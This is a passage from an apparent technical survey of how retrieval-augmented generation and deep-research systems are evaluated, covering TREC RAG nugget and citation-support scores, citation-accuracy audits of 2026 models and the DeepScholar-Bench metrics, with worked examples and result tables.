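These figures can only be compared with others from the same setting. The RMIT-IR run's score rose from 0.39 to 0.48 when GPT-4.1 marked the same answers against the same nuggets.

Searching in several rounds did not guarantee a good answer. An agent from the Laboratory for Analytic Sciences at North Carolina State University scored 0.37, placing second among the 20 runs. But the University of Glasgow's iterative agent scored 0.09, while its other system, which split the narrative into sub-queries and answered each separately, scored 0.22.

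The main retrieval score is nDCG@30, or normalised discounted cumulative gain over the first 30 results. It gives a system credit for each segment's grade and reduces that credit further down the list. In its common form, with gᵢ as the grade of the segment in position i, it is:

DCG@30 = Σ gᵢ / log₂(i + 1), for i from 1 to 30

nDCG@30 = DCG@30 / the highest DCG@30 that any ordering could reach

Suppose a system returns three segments with grades 4, 0 and 2. Its DCG is 4/1 + 0/1.58 + 2/2 = 5.0. The best order of the same segments, 4, 2 and 0, would give 5.26, so the nDCG is 5.0 / 5.26 = 0.95. If the system missed another segment in the collection with a grade of 4, the best possible first three grades are 4, 4 and 2, which give a DCG of 7.52, and the system's nDCG falls to 0.66.

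The best retrieval run scored 0.69. It came from a team at the University of Tokyo and Hitotsubashi University, whose paper appears in NIST's *Proceedings* (2025). The team combined four search methods, added hypothetical answers to the queries and had a language model rerank the results. BM25, a long-established method that scores documents by the query words they contain and gives rare words more weight, reached 0.35. Using SPLADE-v3 alone instead, with no merging or reranking, closed most of the gap, scoring 0.60.

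The best recall among the top 100 segments was only 0.24, but the length of the list limits recall. If a narrative has 500 relevant segments, a list of 100 can contain at most a fifth of them, so the low score doesn't mean that the systems overlooked three-quarters of what was useful.

### Better retrieval without better answers

MIT Lincoln Laboratory's entries show how weakly the two kinds of score can be connected. Its full system splits the narrative into smaller queries, searches with a learned sparse model (one that matches weighted words, like SPLADE-v3), and reranks the results. A language model then writes the answer. The team also submitted versions without the splitting, without the reranker, and without either. For the answer scores below, NIST assessors edited the nuggets and GPT-4.1 marked the answers. The last row pairs the answers written without either step with the retrieval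 run that used only the sparse model, since both appear to use the same search.

| Version | nDCG@30 | Strict vital recall | Sub-narrative coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.625 | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Without the reranker | 0.605 | 0.48 | 0.77 |
| Without splitting the narrative | 0.611 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| Without either | 0.596 | 0.44 | 0.74 |

Removing the reranker lowered the retrieval score by 0.02, while strict vital recall rose by 0.01. That rise is too small to mean anything, since over 22 narratives it amounts to about one extra vital nugget on one list of five nuggets. With the unedited nuggets, the full system led by 0.01, and in the fully automatic setting the two versions tied. Removing both steps did seem to hurt the answers a little.

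The likely reason is that a reranker changes the order of the segments more than their selection. The share of relevant segments in the top 100 was almost the same with the reranker (0.221) as without it (0.214). A language model that reads a long list of evidence can find a fact in the twentieth segment as easily as in the fifth, so it may gain little from the better order.

Other teams' runs are consistent with this. The team from Tokyo and Hitotsubashi wrote answers from the organisers' list and, separately, from its own winning search. The organisers' pipeline had an nDCG@30 of about 0.65, compared with 0.69 for the team's own. The answers scored 0.48 with the organisers' list and 0.49 with the team's search.

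The CFDA team made a similar comparison, but its own search was much weaker, with no retrieval run scoring above 0.53. When a GPT model wrote the answers, they scored 0.38 using the organisers' list and 0.37 using the team's own search. With a Llama model, they scored 0.33 and 0.27. The weaker search apparently made almost no difference to the GPT model's score but lowered the Llama model's.

How a system selects evidence and writes its answer can make a larger difference. Li and Yu, whose work also appears in NIST's volume, entered only the augmented-generation task. Their main system chose varied evidence, condensed it and wrote its answer from that. Its strict vital recall was 0.35, compared with 0.18 for their simplest system, which had the same supplied segments but mostly joined passages together.

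A high nugget score in 2025 is therefore weak evidence of good searching, at least among systems whose search is already reasonable. A vital fact about athletes' pay may be in hundreds of segments, and a system needs to find only one of them. Search seems to matter more for single-answer questions, where missing one document can put the right answer out of reach. When Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues gave GPT-6.1 Sol the supporting documents for the 34 questions it had got wrong using its own searches, it answered 32 of them correctly.

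### What changed in 2026

The 119 narratives of 2026 average 83 words, and half contain at least two question marks. Systems search ClimbMix, which NVIDIA put together for training language models, and can write answers of up to 1,024 words. Without the augmented-generation task, the evaluation no longer directly compares systems that write from the same supplied list.

Systems also have to set the number of documents they return for each narrative. In 2025, every retrieval run could return 100 segments, and extra poor ones at the bottom didn't lower nDCG@30. Under the new instructions, systems should return all the useful documents and no others, so returning too few lowers recall and returning too many lowers precision. Irankhah and colleagues kept a document if either of two language models gave it a grade of at least 2. Their lists ranged from 1 to 99 documents, with a median of 59.

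The track now also scores the facts in the retrieved documents separately from those in the answer, which helps show where facts are lost. This score, called nugget gain, gives a full point for a vital fact and half a point for an okay one. The documents that Irankhah and colleagues retrieved earned 0.910 of this credit on the human-written nuggets, but their answers fully stated only 0.461 of the vital ones. The two systems did not use exactly the same documents, because the one that wrote the answers worked from the top 40 before the cut. Even so, most of the loss must have come after the search.

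The team's tests on 22 of the 2025 narratives show where this loss occurred. The retrieved documents contained 98% of the vital facts, so a better search could not have helped much. The sentences the system picked out as evidence contained 71%, and the final answers fully stated 36%. Even when given the correct nuggets, the system reached only 48%.

Zendel and colleagues also found that the choice of model to write the answer mattered most. They changed one part of a research agent at a time and had a language model grade the answers to 15 development requests from 0 to 3. The agent averaged 2.267 with GPT-5.6 Sol as the writer and 1.2 with GPT-OSS-120B. Ten of twelve changes to the search and planning steps moved the average by no more than 0.067, equivalent to one point on one request.

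### Nugget coverage in 2026

NIST assessed the 2026 answers in two batches. The first covered 17 narratives, for which people wrote rubrics based on their own idea of what a good answer needs. The second covered 25 narratives, for which assessors wrote nuggets from documents and AutoNuggetizer wrote a separate list. GPT-6.1 Sol scored the answers against the rubrics and both sets of nuggets, so even the scores for human-written nuggets were assigned automatically. Assessors also compared whole answers side by side.

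The table gives strict vital recall. The official figures known so far come from two participating teams' papers. These papers include the track's best, median and lowest scores but don't name the other teams. The four named agents are from Zendel and colleagues, and DM-Lab is Irankhah and colleagues' system.

| System | Average words | Human rubrics (17 narratives) | Human nuggets (25) | Automatic nuggets (same 25) |
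|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest in the track | | 0.892 | 0.729 | 0.666 |
| brief-hybrid | 834 | 0.892 | 0.691 | 0.644 |
| facets | 613 | 0.831 | 0.627 | 0.390 |
| owa-glm5 | 754 | 0.853 | 0.550 | 0.288 |
| facetrag | 389 | 0.600 | 0.460 | 0.139 |
| DM-Lab | 996 | 0.536 | 0.461 | 0.077 |
| Track median | | 0.716 | 0.488 | 0.155 |
| Lowest in the track | | 0.039 | 0.076 | 0.002 |

These scores are higher than most 2025 scores, but they don't show how much systems improved, because the narratives, the collection, the marker and the role people played in marking all changed, and the length limit more than doubled.

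The choice of nugget list had a large effect on scores. The median answer stated 49% of the vital nuggets that people wrote and 16% of those that AutoNuggetizer wrote for the same narratives. The answers and the marker were the same, so the lists must account for the difference. The automatic lists probably contain more facts, or more specific ones. The choice of list also changed the gaps between systems. The facets agent's score was 91% of brief-hybrid's on the human nuggets, but only 61% on the automatic ones.

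Longer answers tended to score higher, especially on the automatic nuggets. Zendel and colleagues measured the rank correlation between length and coverage on each narrative and found that it averaged 0.42 for the human rubrics and 0.72 for the automatic nuggets. Length can't fully explain the scores, though, because DM-Lab's answers were the longest in the table, at 996 words on average, and scored lowest on the automatic nuggets.

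Small differences between the leading systems mean little here too. A statistical test found no significant difference on any coverage score between four of the agents from Zendel and colleagues, including brief-hybrid. Two of the 25 narratives have no vital nuggets in the human-written list, and every system gets zero for them, so the highest possible average is 23/25 = 0.92. Excluding them raises the best run's average from 0.729 to 0.79.

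A zero can also come from a fault unrelated to searching, which the score alone doesn't reveal. For a narrative about the rules on using AI in hiring, owa-glm5 searched 12 times and drafted 922 words. A review step then prompted it to add a citation to the first sentence. It returned only that sentence, 21 words long, and the software accepted it as the whole report. Two other agents stated every nugget for this narrative. If owa-glm5 had done the same, its average on the human nuggets would have been 0.59 instead of 0.55.

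### Errors, structure and missing facts

Errors do not lower a nugget score, and Pradeep and colleagues state that their 2024 evaluation does not consider invented statements. The track addresses this mainly by checking separately whether cited sources support the answer's statements, but a false statement copied accurately from an unreliable page passes that check.

A related problem is that a language model may state a fact from memory, such as that athletes' pay is unequal, and get credit for the nugget without having found a source. For anyone measuring how well a system searches, this matters as much as it does with BrowseComp.

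*Beyond Relevance* (2026), a study of how retrieval affects the facts in an answer, is stricter and credits a nugget only if the answer cites a document that contains it. In the sports example, the statement about pay would get no credit if it cited a page about stadium names. This rule ties the score more closely to the evidence, though a model could still write from memory and look for a suitable citation afterwards. The rule also doesn't penalize false statements.

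Structure has no effect on the score either. DM-Lab's system turns each piece of evidence into a claim and each claim into a sentence, then puts the sentences in the order it selected them. Its answers average 67 sentences, and Irankhah and colleagues concede that they can read like lists of facts with weak transitions. Rearranging the sentences into a clear argument would not earn any more nuggets. The side-by-side comparisons that the track added in 2026 let assessors reward clarity, so teams may have to choose between including more facts and writing an answer people prefer to read.

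The last gap is that the list can omit relevant facts. In 2025, the nuggets came from segments that some system had retrieved and a grader had marked as at least related. NIST assessors had time to judge segments from only each team's three highest-priority retrieval runs. If a system finds an important study that none of those runs returned, the study's findings may not become nuggets, in which case the answer gets no credit for them. The system's retrieval score can also drop, because evaluators usually count unjudged documents as irrelevant.

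Sub-narratives reduce this problem a little, because their writers start from the request rather than the documents. If no segment covers how mindset affects athletes, that aspect is still on the list, so the gap is visible. The human rubrics of 2026 appear not to depend on retrieved documents at all, but this means an assessor may ask for a fact that the collection doesn't contain. The top score of 0.892 suggests that this was uncommon.

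Missing judgments matter most to people who reuse the test. NIST's *2025 RAG Search Track* (2025) offers the narratives, relevance judgments and nuggets for download, so anyone can score a new system without hiring assessors. But a new system is likely to find some documents that nobody has graded. Irankhah and colleagues tested their search on 22 of the 2025 narratives, using grades that language models had given to ClimbMix documents. About 10% of the documents in the search's top 30 had no grade and counted as irrelevant. Before concluding that a new system searches badly, a tester should count its ungraded results and read a sample of them.

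## Checking that cited sources support the text

Benchmarks score citation support separately from content because a correct statement can have an irrelevant citation. In TREC's nugget scoring, for example, a correct statement about athletes' pay earns credit even if its citation leads to a page about stadium names. A reader who follows that citation has to search again to find out whether the statement is true.

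Under the grading instructions in *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for research reports, the LLM judge checks separately whether the cited source supports a claim and whether the claim is true. The judge must use only the cited source for the first check but can use all the evidence supplied for the second. A true claim with an irrelevant citation therefore passes only the check for truth.

A reader can't tell from the quality of an answer whether its citations are right. *OpenBioRQ* (2026), which tests agents on unsolved biomedical questions, detected no link between citing the wrong paper and whether the answer was otherwise well grounded, though its data don't rule one out.

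### TREC's three grades

In TREC RAG, an assessor reads one sentence of an answer next to one passage that the sentence cites, and gives one of three grades:

- **Full support (1 point):** the passage backs all the information in the sentence.
- **Partial support (0.5 points):** the passage backs some of it.
- **No support (0 points):** the passage backs none of it.

A sentence without a citation automatically counts as having no support. In 2025, a system could list several passages for each sentence, but NIST assessors graded only the first passage.

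Upadhyay and colleagues illustrate this with the passage about college scholarships, racial integration and the business of sport. The passage does not support a sentence about how COVID-19 disrupted training and sponsorship. It only partially supports a sentence about Jackie Robinson breaking racial barriers, because that sentence adds that racial inequality is still a critical concern. It fully supports a third sentence, which calls the impact of sport on society "multi-faceted" and lists pay, inclusion, culture and business, although this sentence does little more than repeat the narrative. Vague sentences are easier to support than specific ones, so a system can raise its score by making vaguer claims.

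The scale also has no grade for contradiction. A sentence that reverses its source's finding would presumably get zero, the same as a sentence with an irrelevant source, although the reversal is more likely to mislead. The judge in *CompareDR* has a separate label for contradicted claims.

### Weighted precision and weighted recall

TREC turns the grades into two scores. Weighted precision is the average number of points per citation, and weighted recall is the average number of points per sentence:

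weighted precision = total points / number of graded citations

weighted recall = total points / number of sentences in the answer

Upadhyay and colleagues give an example of an answer with three sentences. The first scores 0.5 because its cited passage partly supports it, the second scores 1 because its cited passage fully supports it, and the third scores 0 because it has no citation. Precision is the total score divided by the number of cited sentences, 1.5 / 2 = 0.75. Recall is the total divided by the number of all sentences, 1.5 / 3 = 0.5.

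When assessors grade one citation per sentence, dividing recall by precision gives the share of sentences that have a citation. In the example this is 0.5 / 0.75, or two-thirds. One 2025 run, grilllab-gpt45-gen, had a precision of 0.51 and a recall of 0.31, so it cited a source for roughly 60% of its sentences.

### Adding and deleting citations

The 2026 rules allow up to three citations per sentence, listed strongest first, and an uncited sentence still gets zero for recall. To test their own system, Irankhah and colleagues approximated precision and recall with formulas that use every citation. For precision, they average the points over all citations. For recall, they average the points within each sentence and then average those results over all sentences. The table applies these formulas to changes in the three-sentence example.

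| Change to the answer | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Add a fully supporting citation to the uncited sentence | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Add an irrelevant citation to the uncited sentence | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Delete the partly supporting citation | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| Add an irrelevant second citation to the fully supported sentence | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Add a source that backs the rest of the partly supported sentence | 0.67 | 0.50 |

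The last change helps the reader because the two sources together now support the whole sentence. But each source alone supports only part of it, so precision falls and recall stays the same. If the system instead split the sentence in two and gave each half its own citation, precision would rise to 1 and recall to 0.75.

Deleting weak citations is an easy way to raise precision. DM-Lab's system used GPT-4.1 mini to check each citation against up to 4,000 characters of the cited document, then deleted the citations that the model labelled "no support". In the team's own tests, this raised precision from 0.725 to 0.926 and left recall at 0.731. Recall probably stayed the same because most of the deleted citations were the only ones in their sentences and had earned no points.

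In the team's submitted answers, 1,948 of 8,003 sentences (24.3%) had no citation. Deleting a bad citation leaves the reader with an unsupported statement and no source to check it against. Irankhah and colleagues suggest revising the sentence during the citation check, which would address the statement itself.

### Support scores in TREC 2025

NIST assessors graded support on 17 narratives in 2025. The runs' weighted recall ranged from below 0.04 to 0.84, with the middle of the field around 0.4. GPT-OSS 120B ranked the runs in a similar order but graded more leniently. The table compares the assessors' support scores with strict vital recall, which assessors marked by hand on 22 narratives.

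| Run | Team | Did its own search | Weighted recall (support) | Strict vital recall (nuggets) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no-llm-refined | WING-II | No | 0.84 | 0.06 |
| IDACCS-hybrid-gpt4-1 | IDACCS | No | 0.79 | 0.19 |
| combined | WaterlooClarke | Yes | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| LAS-agentic-RAG-agent | North Carolina State | Yes | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Kun-Third | RMIT-IR | Yes | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| genSubQ_merge | Glasgow | Yes | Below 0.04 | 0.22 |

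Across the 20 runs with both scores, the rankings for support and nuggets are almost unrelated (Kendall's tau −0.05). The run with the best support came last on nuggets, and support was below average in the run with the most nuggets.

The WING-II run's name suggests that it assembled its answers without a language model. Sentences copied from a passage are bound to match it, but they may leave out most of what the user asked about. Assessors compared each sentence with only the first passage it cited, which puts systems that combine facts from several passages in one sentence at a disadvantage. The RMIT-IR run may therefore have lost some points because of this rule and not because its statements were unsupported.

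These scores are weak evidence of how well a system searches, because 11 of the 12 runs with the highest weighted recall generated their answers from the organisers' list of passages and did no search of their own.

### Supporting one claim or every claim

DeepScholar-Bench also has two citation scores, but they don't correspond exactly to TREC's. Patel and colleagues define them as follows:

- **Citation precision** is the share of citations whose source supports at least one claim in the sentence.
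- **Claim coverage** is the share of sentences in which the cited sources, taken together, support every claim.

For example, the sentence "Colleges earn large revenues from sport, and most of their athletes receive no salary" might cite sources A, B and C. A supports the claim about revenues, B supports the claim about salaries, and C is irrelevant. Two of the three citations are precise, so citation precision is 0.67. A and B together support the whole sentence, so it counts as covered. If the writer removes B, precision falls to 0.5 and the sentence is no longer covered. TREC's 2025 assessors would have looked only at A and rated the support as partial, with or without B.

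Claim coverage also uses a sliding window, which by default lets a sentence draw on sources cited in the sentence before or after it. Scholars often cite a study once and describe it over two sentences, and without the window the second sentence would fail. But the window can also credit a sentence with a source that the writer cited for something else.

Patel and colleagues tried windows of zero to five sentences on each side, and wider windows raised the coverage of every system. They note that with a very wide window, the supporting citation may be too far from the claim for a reader to connect them. The judge also treats the query's description of the new paper as a source for every sentence, so a statement about that paper can pass without a citation, whereas TREC would give it zero.

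#### Two 2025 systems compared

About 40% of the citations in text from OpenAI's DeepResearch supported something in their sentence (a citation precision of 0.399), but nearby sources fully supported only about one sentence in seven (a claim coverage of 0.138). Long stretches without citations would produce this pattern, because uncited sentences lower coverage but not precision. A search agent built on Claude Opus 4 scored 0.701 for precision and 0.760 for coverage.

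OpenAI's DeepResearch included more of the exemplars' facts than any other system in the comparison, but its citation coverage was low, so on this benchmark too, good content did not guarantee good citations. The underlying model may not be the main reason for the low coverage, since a search agent built on o3, a close relative of DeepResearch's model, had a coverage of 0.495. Patel and colleagues' reference pipeline, which filters and ranks sources before writing, reached a citation precision of 0.944 and a coverage of 0.895 with GPT-4.1 and Claude.

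#### Why human writers scored too low

The automatic scores for the human-written sections were misleadingly low because the judge received only the title and abstract of each source. Nobody had recorded which part of each source the writer relied on. For an AI system, the evaluators could record the exact snippets it had read and give those to the judge.

The judge marks an accurate citation as unsupported when the source's abstract omits the cited finding. For example, an economist might cite a survey of college athletes for lower pay among women, which the survey reports in a table on its ninth page but not in its abstract. Patel and colleagues instead checked a small sample by hand, and estimated a precision of 0.900 and a coverage of 0.850 for human writers. The pipeline's 0.944 doesn't show that it cites more accurately than scholars do, because the human figures come from a different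 method and a small sample.

The same problem can affect any judge that sees only part of a source. TREC largely avoids it because systems cite ten-sentence segments, which assessors can read in full.

### Citation accuracy in 2026

Audits from 2026 found several kinds of errors, the most basic being citations to sources that don't exist. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that 3–13% of the web addresses cited by the tested systems were fabricated. It argues that support scores are too high when evaluators don't check whether the cited addresses exist.

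A real source can still be on the wrong subject. *BizSage* (2026), a paper about a business research agent, describes an audit of 20 literature surveys from each of several systems. The surveys from InternAgent-1.5 had only five fabricated citations, but about 40% of the valid ones came from unrelated fields. Looking up each reference in a bibliographic database would not catch these off-topic citations.

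The most common problem seems to be that the cited page is real and relevant but does not support the specific statement. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) gave 130 research queries to 14 models with web search. They checked whether each cited link opened, whether the page was on the same subject as the claim, and whether it supported the claim's facts. The table shows five of the models.

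| Model | Link opens | Page is relevant | Page backs the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

A reader who only opens the links and glances at the pages would therefore get far too favourable an impression. Newer models have since replaced these and may do better. The test was also strict. It gave no partial credit, and when a citation came at the end of a passage, the software applied it to all the uncited sentences before it. A writer who meant the citation only for the last sentence would lose points on the others.

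Partial credit makes a large difference to citation scores. *OpenBioRQ* audited 4,649 real citations from three models, GLM-5.1, Qwen3.6 and DeepSeek-V4. The cited paper fully supported the claim in 37.4% of cases, partly supported it in 46.7% and was the wrong paper in 15.9%. These citations score 0.37 if only full support counts, but would score 0.61 with TREC's half points for partial support.

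The choice of test can change a system's apparent accuracy even more. OpenAI's Deep Research had a citation accuracy of 78% on DeepResearch Bench, a set of 100 expert-level tasks, according to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*. On DeepScholar-Bench, its citation precision was about half that. The tasks, the sources the system could search and the judging all differed, so neither number measures how accurately it cites in general.

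#### More searching, less accurate citations

Agents tend to do better on BrowseComp when they can search more, but Onweller and colleagues found that citations became less reliable as they raised the limit on tool calls, such as searches and page fetches. With a limit of 2 calls, cited pages supported 78.6% of GPT-5.4's statements. This fell to 45.9% with 10 calls and 16.7% with 150. Claude Opus 4.6 declined more slowly, from 80.0% to 57.9%. Nearly all links still worked and led to relevant pages.

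They attribute the decline to information overload: a model with more material is more likely to mix up its sources. That is plausible, but an agent that searches more may also write longer reports with more specific statements, which are harder to support. Some of the figures may also rest on few citations, so the direction of the trend is more reliable than the size of any single change. For example, with a limit of 10 calls, 92.3% of Claude Opus 4.6's links worked, which is what 12 out of 13 would give.

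### Unreliable sources and better ones left out

A support score does not account for the quality of the source. If a student essay describes sport as a mirror of society's values, a sentence that makes the same point and cites the essay is fully supported, and it scores as highly as one backed by a careful sociological study.

In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) measured whether sources supported the answers separately from the choice of source. They collected answers from ten models with web search to 11,200 real questions, and an LLM judge assessed 761,495 citations. In 30.6% of the citations, the answer misrepresented its source, usually by stating something the source did not contain.

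They scored how suitable each type of publication was for each subject, from 1 to 5, and counted scores of 1 or 2 as unsuitable. For example, a personal blog may be acceptable for a cooking question but not for a medical one. By this standard, 27.1% of citations came from unsuitable sources. The true share may be higher, because many forum pages blocked the software that downloaded the sources and were therefore left out of the analysis.

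Models that were good at choosing suitable sources were often bad at representing them accurately, and vice versa. GPT-5 chose unsuitable sources for only 8.0% of its citations but misrepresented the source in 42.3%. Claude Haiku misrepresented the source in only 12.3% but chose unsuitable sources for 30.1%. A benchmark that tested only support would therefore rank Claude Haiku far ahead, despite its worse choice of sources.

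Seo and colleagues also report that all ten models reached the same conclusion on a question about vitamin A in fish oil. Anthropic's models cited the US National Institutes of Health and represented it accurately. Perplexity's and Google's models cited marketing blogs, and 80–100% of those citations misrepresented the page. Someone reading only the answers would have had no reason to prefer one over another.

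Scoring sources by type of publication is crude, since a careful blog post can be more reliable than a poor paper. It also doesn't show whether the agent ignored a better source. If an agent retrieves both a national survey of athletes' salaries and a newspaper column that mentions it, but cites only the column, the support judge checks only the column. A tester can find the omission by comparing the citations with the agent's log of retrieved documents. If the agent never retrieved the survey, the tester needs an independent list of sources that a good answer should cite.

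## Grading a generated related-work section: DeepScholar-Bench

DeepScholar-Bench uses a paper's human-written related-work section as the exemplar and takes from it the list of sources that a good answer should cite. Academics write thousands of these sections every year, so Patel and colleagues can collect new queries and reference answers automatically instead of paying experts to write them.

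*TaxAgent*, one of the papers in the test, uses a language model to design tax policy. Its own related-work section begins with traditional tax systems and cites a 2015 study by Hilary Hoynes and Ankur Patel on policies for reducing inequality. A system that sees only the abstract has to work out that it needs research in economics as well as computer science.

### Turning papers into test queries

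The papers come from arXiv, an online archive where researchers post their work, often before a journal or conference publishes it. A program downloads papers from chosen subject areas and dates, and applies four filters:

- **First version only:** a revised version may fall within the chosen dates even though the original was online much earlier, when a model could have seen it in training.
- **Accepted at a conference:** the authors' note in the archive must mention acceptance or publication. This filter is optional.
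- **A related-work section:** the paper must have a section explicitly labelled as related work.
- **A usable bibliography:** the paper's source files must include well-formatted entries, so that the program can identify each cited work.

The program extracts the related-work section and looks up the cited works in arXiv and OpenAlex, an open database of scholarly publications.

The June 2025 set has 63 papers that appeared between April and June of that year, after the release of Llama 4, the main open model in the tests. They come from 18 areas of computer science and cover subjects such as brain-tumour scans, cloud network costs and text search in Amharic. About 63% of the works they cite are on arXiv. The project's download page, *DeepScholarBench Dataset*, also mentions a filter for authors with an h-index of at least 25, meaning at least 25 papers with at least 25 citations each, but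 Patel and colleagues do not list this filter in their paper. If they applied it, the exemplars reflect how established researchers choose their sources.

The November 2025 set has 200 papers from more than 75 subject areas in computer science, physics, quantitative biology, economics and quantitative finance.

Patel and colleagues planned to release a new set every month, but the download page offers only the June 2025 papers. The public ranking, Guestrin Lab's *DeepScholar-Bench Leaderboard* (2025), lists six systems and was last updated on 28 August 2025. Researchers still use the June set. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) combines the set's 63 papers and the works they cite into a fixed collection of 1,062 documents. That collection is much easier to search than arXiv, because nearly every document in it is cited by one of the 63 papers. Testers who want new queries can run the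 pipeline themselves with a subject area and a start date.

### Five scores for content and sources

Two of the benchmark's seven metrics check citations. The other five measure organisation, facts and choice of sources, and each appears to depend on the exemplar in some way.

| Metric | What it measures | What it takes from the exemplar |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation | How often a judge prefers the system's text | The text, for a side-by-side comparison |
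| Nugget coverage | Share of the exemplar's facts that the system states | The list of facts |
| Relevance rate | Average relevance of the cited sources | The text, which the judge uses as a guide to the subject |
| Reference coverage | Share of the exemplar's important references that the system cites | The list of references |
| Document importance | How highly cited the system's typical source is | The citation count of its typical reference |

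For organisation, an LLM judge chooses the better-structured of the generated and human-written sections. It is told to consider logical order, paragraph cohesion and clarity, and to ignore breadth, citation accuracy and depth of analysis. It compares each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, in case it favours the text it reads first. If the two verdicts differ, the system seems to get half a win, since one system's score of 0.849 equals 53.5 wins out of 63. A system whose sections are as well organised as the human-written ones would score about 0.5.

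Nugget coverage uses the method from TREC RAG, but the nuggets come from the exemplar instead of retrieved documents. It also counts okay nuggets as well as vital ones:

nugget coverage = nuggets fully stated / all nuggets

The remaining three metrics concern the sources:

relevance rate = sum of relevance grades / (2 × number of cited sources)

reference coverage = important references cited / all important references

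document importance = min(median citation count of the system's sources / median citation count of the exemplar's sources, 1)

The relevance grades run from 0 to 2. Suppose a system receives the abstract of a paper on college athletes' pay and cites five sources, which the judge grades 2, 2, 1, 1 and 0. The relevance rate is 6/10 = 0.6. If the exemplar has eight important references and the system cites two of them, its reference coverage is 2/8 = 0.25.

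Suppose the five sources have 2, 5, 8, 60 and 300 citations, and the exemplar's median is 40. The system's median is 8, so its document importance is 8/40 = 0.2. If the system drops the three least-cited sources, its median rises to 180 and its document importance rises to the maximum of 1. A system can therefore raise this score by citing fewer sources. Of the three source metrics, only reference coverage directly penalises a short list of sources.

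The published description of the relevance rate is inconsistent. The formula uses grades from 0 to 2, but the judge's printed instructions specify 0 or 1. Those grades would cap the rate at 0.5, yet several systems scored above 0.6. The instructions also include the human-written section, although Patel and colleagues say the judge grades each source against the query. Anyone reproducing the scores should check the code first.

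### Results for 2025 systems

Patel and colleagues tested OpenAI's DeepResearch, three open-source research systems and search agents built on five language models. They also built their own system, DeepScholar-ref, which follows fixed steps instead of deciding for itself when to stop searching:

1. A language model writes two search queries from the abstract, and each query returns up to 50 papers.
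2. The model summarises the results and writes two more queries.
3. A language model removes irrelevant papers, ranks the rest and keeps the best 30.
4. A language model writes the section from those papers.

In the main tests, systems could search only through arXiv's search interface, with a date limit to keep out later papers. The DeepResearch scores therefore don't reflect the product OpenAI sells, which has access to the whole web. The table shows results on the June 2025 set. Where it lists two models for DeepScholar-ref, GPT-4.1 did the filtering and ranking.

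| System | Organisation | Nugget coverage | Relevance rate | Reference coverage | Document importance | Geometric mean of all seven metrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written exemplars | 0.500 | 1.000 | 0.585 | 1.000 | 1.000 | |
| OpenAI DeepResearch | 0.857 | 0.392 | 0.629 | 0.187 | 0.124 | 0.309 |
| Search agent (o3) | 0.849 | 0.348 | 0.610 | 0.165 | 0.026 | 0.287 |
| DeepScholar-ref (GPT-4.1, Claude) | 0.698 | 0.307 | 0.610 | 0.152 | 0.009 | 0.286 |
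| DeepScholar-ref (GPT-4.1, o3) | 0.857 | 0.384 | 0.645 | 0.167 | 0.007 | 0.285 |
| Search agent (Claude Opus 4) | 0.698 | 0.307 | 0.583 | 0.131 | 0.008 | 0.256 |
| Search agent (Llama 4) | 0.151 | 0.193 | 0.445 | 0.060 | 0.009 | 0.135 |
| OpenScholar (Llama 4) | 0.309 | 0.278 | 0.017 | 0.008 | 0.013 | 0.042 |

The better systems wrote well-organised text on the right subject but missed most of the facts and sources in the exemplars. The exemplars average 11.5 important references on arXiv, so DeepResearch's reference coverage of 0.187 means it typically cited about two of them. It stated only 39% of the nuggets, even though it averaged 864 words compared with the human authors' 497.

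The three source metrics count only valid arXiv links in the text. OpenScholar drew many of its sources from its own index of academic papers, and a paper it cited without an arXiv link would not count. Its relevance rate of 0.017 therefore probably doesn't mean that nearly all its sources were off-topic.

According to Patel and colleagues, DeepScholar-ref had on average about twice the reference coverage of search agents with the same main model. With GPT-4.1, coverage rose from 0.050 for the search agent to 0.166 for DeepScholar-ref. It rose from 0.061 to 0.181 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only from 0.165 to 0.167 with o3. DeepScholar-ref's fixed procedure seems to have helped models that searched poorly on their own, while o3 found about as many of the references without it.

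DeepResearch was also the most expensive system, at $5.02 per section, and took more than ten minutes to write each one. The o3 search agent cost $0.15 per section and took less than half as long, with nugget coverage only 4 points lower.

The leaderboard gives DeepResearch a reference coverage of 0.228 and a document importance of 0.176, both higher than in the paper. Its other five scores are identical. Every other system on the leaderboard also scores higher on those two metrics than it does in the paper, so the reference lists or citation counts probably changed, not the systems' answers. A comparison that mixes scores from the leaderboard and the paper could therefore be misleading.

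### How one metric can reverse the ranking

The overall score is the geometric mean of the seven metrics, which is the seventh root of their product. For DeepResearch, with the two citation metrics last, it is:

(0.857 × 0.392 × 0.629 × 0.187 × 0.124 × 0.399 × 0.138)^(1/7) = 0.309

DeepScholar-ref with GPT-4.1 and Claude scores 0.286, mainly because its document importance is only 0.009. If that one figure rose to DeepResearch's 0.124, its overall score would be:

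(0.698 × 0.307 × 0.610 × 0.152 × 0.124 × 0.944 × 0.895)^(1/7) = 0.41

DeepScholar-ref would then be well ahead of DeepResearch. Even without the change, it leads by 0.52 to 0.39 on an ordinary average, because its citation metrics are so much higher.

With a geometric mean, high scores on some metrics can't mask a serious weakness on another. But doubling a score from 0.009 to 0.018 raises the mean by the same factor as doubling one from 0.4 to 0.8. Small absolute changes in the lowest metric can therefore decide the ranking, which is a problem if that metric is unreliable.

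Document importance seems unreliable. The table compares two systems on the June and November sets. The November overall scores are calculated from the seven published metrics.

| System | Document importance, June | Overall, June | Document importance, November | Overall, November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search agent (o3) | 0.026 | 0.287 | 0.763 | 0.42 |
| DeepScholar-ref (GPT-4.1, o3) | 0.007 | 0.285 | 0.054 | 0.30 |

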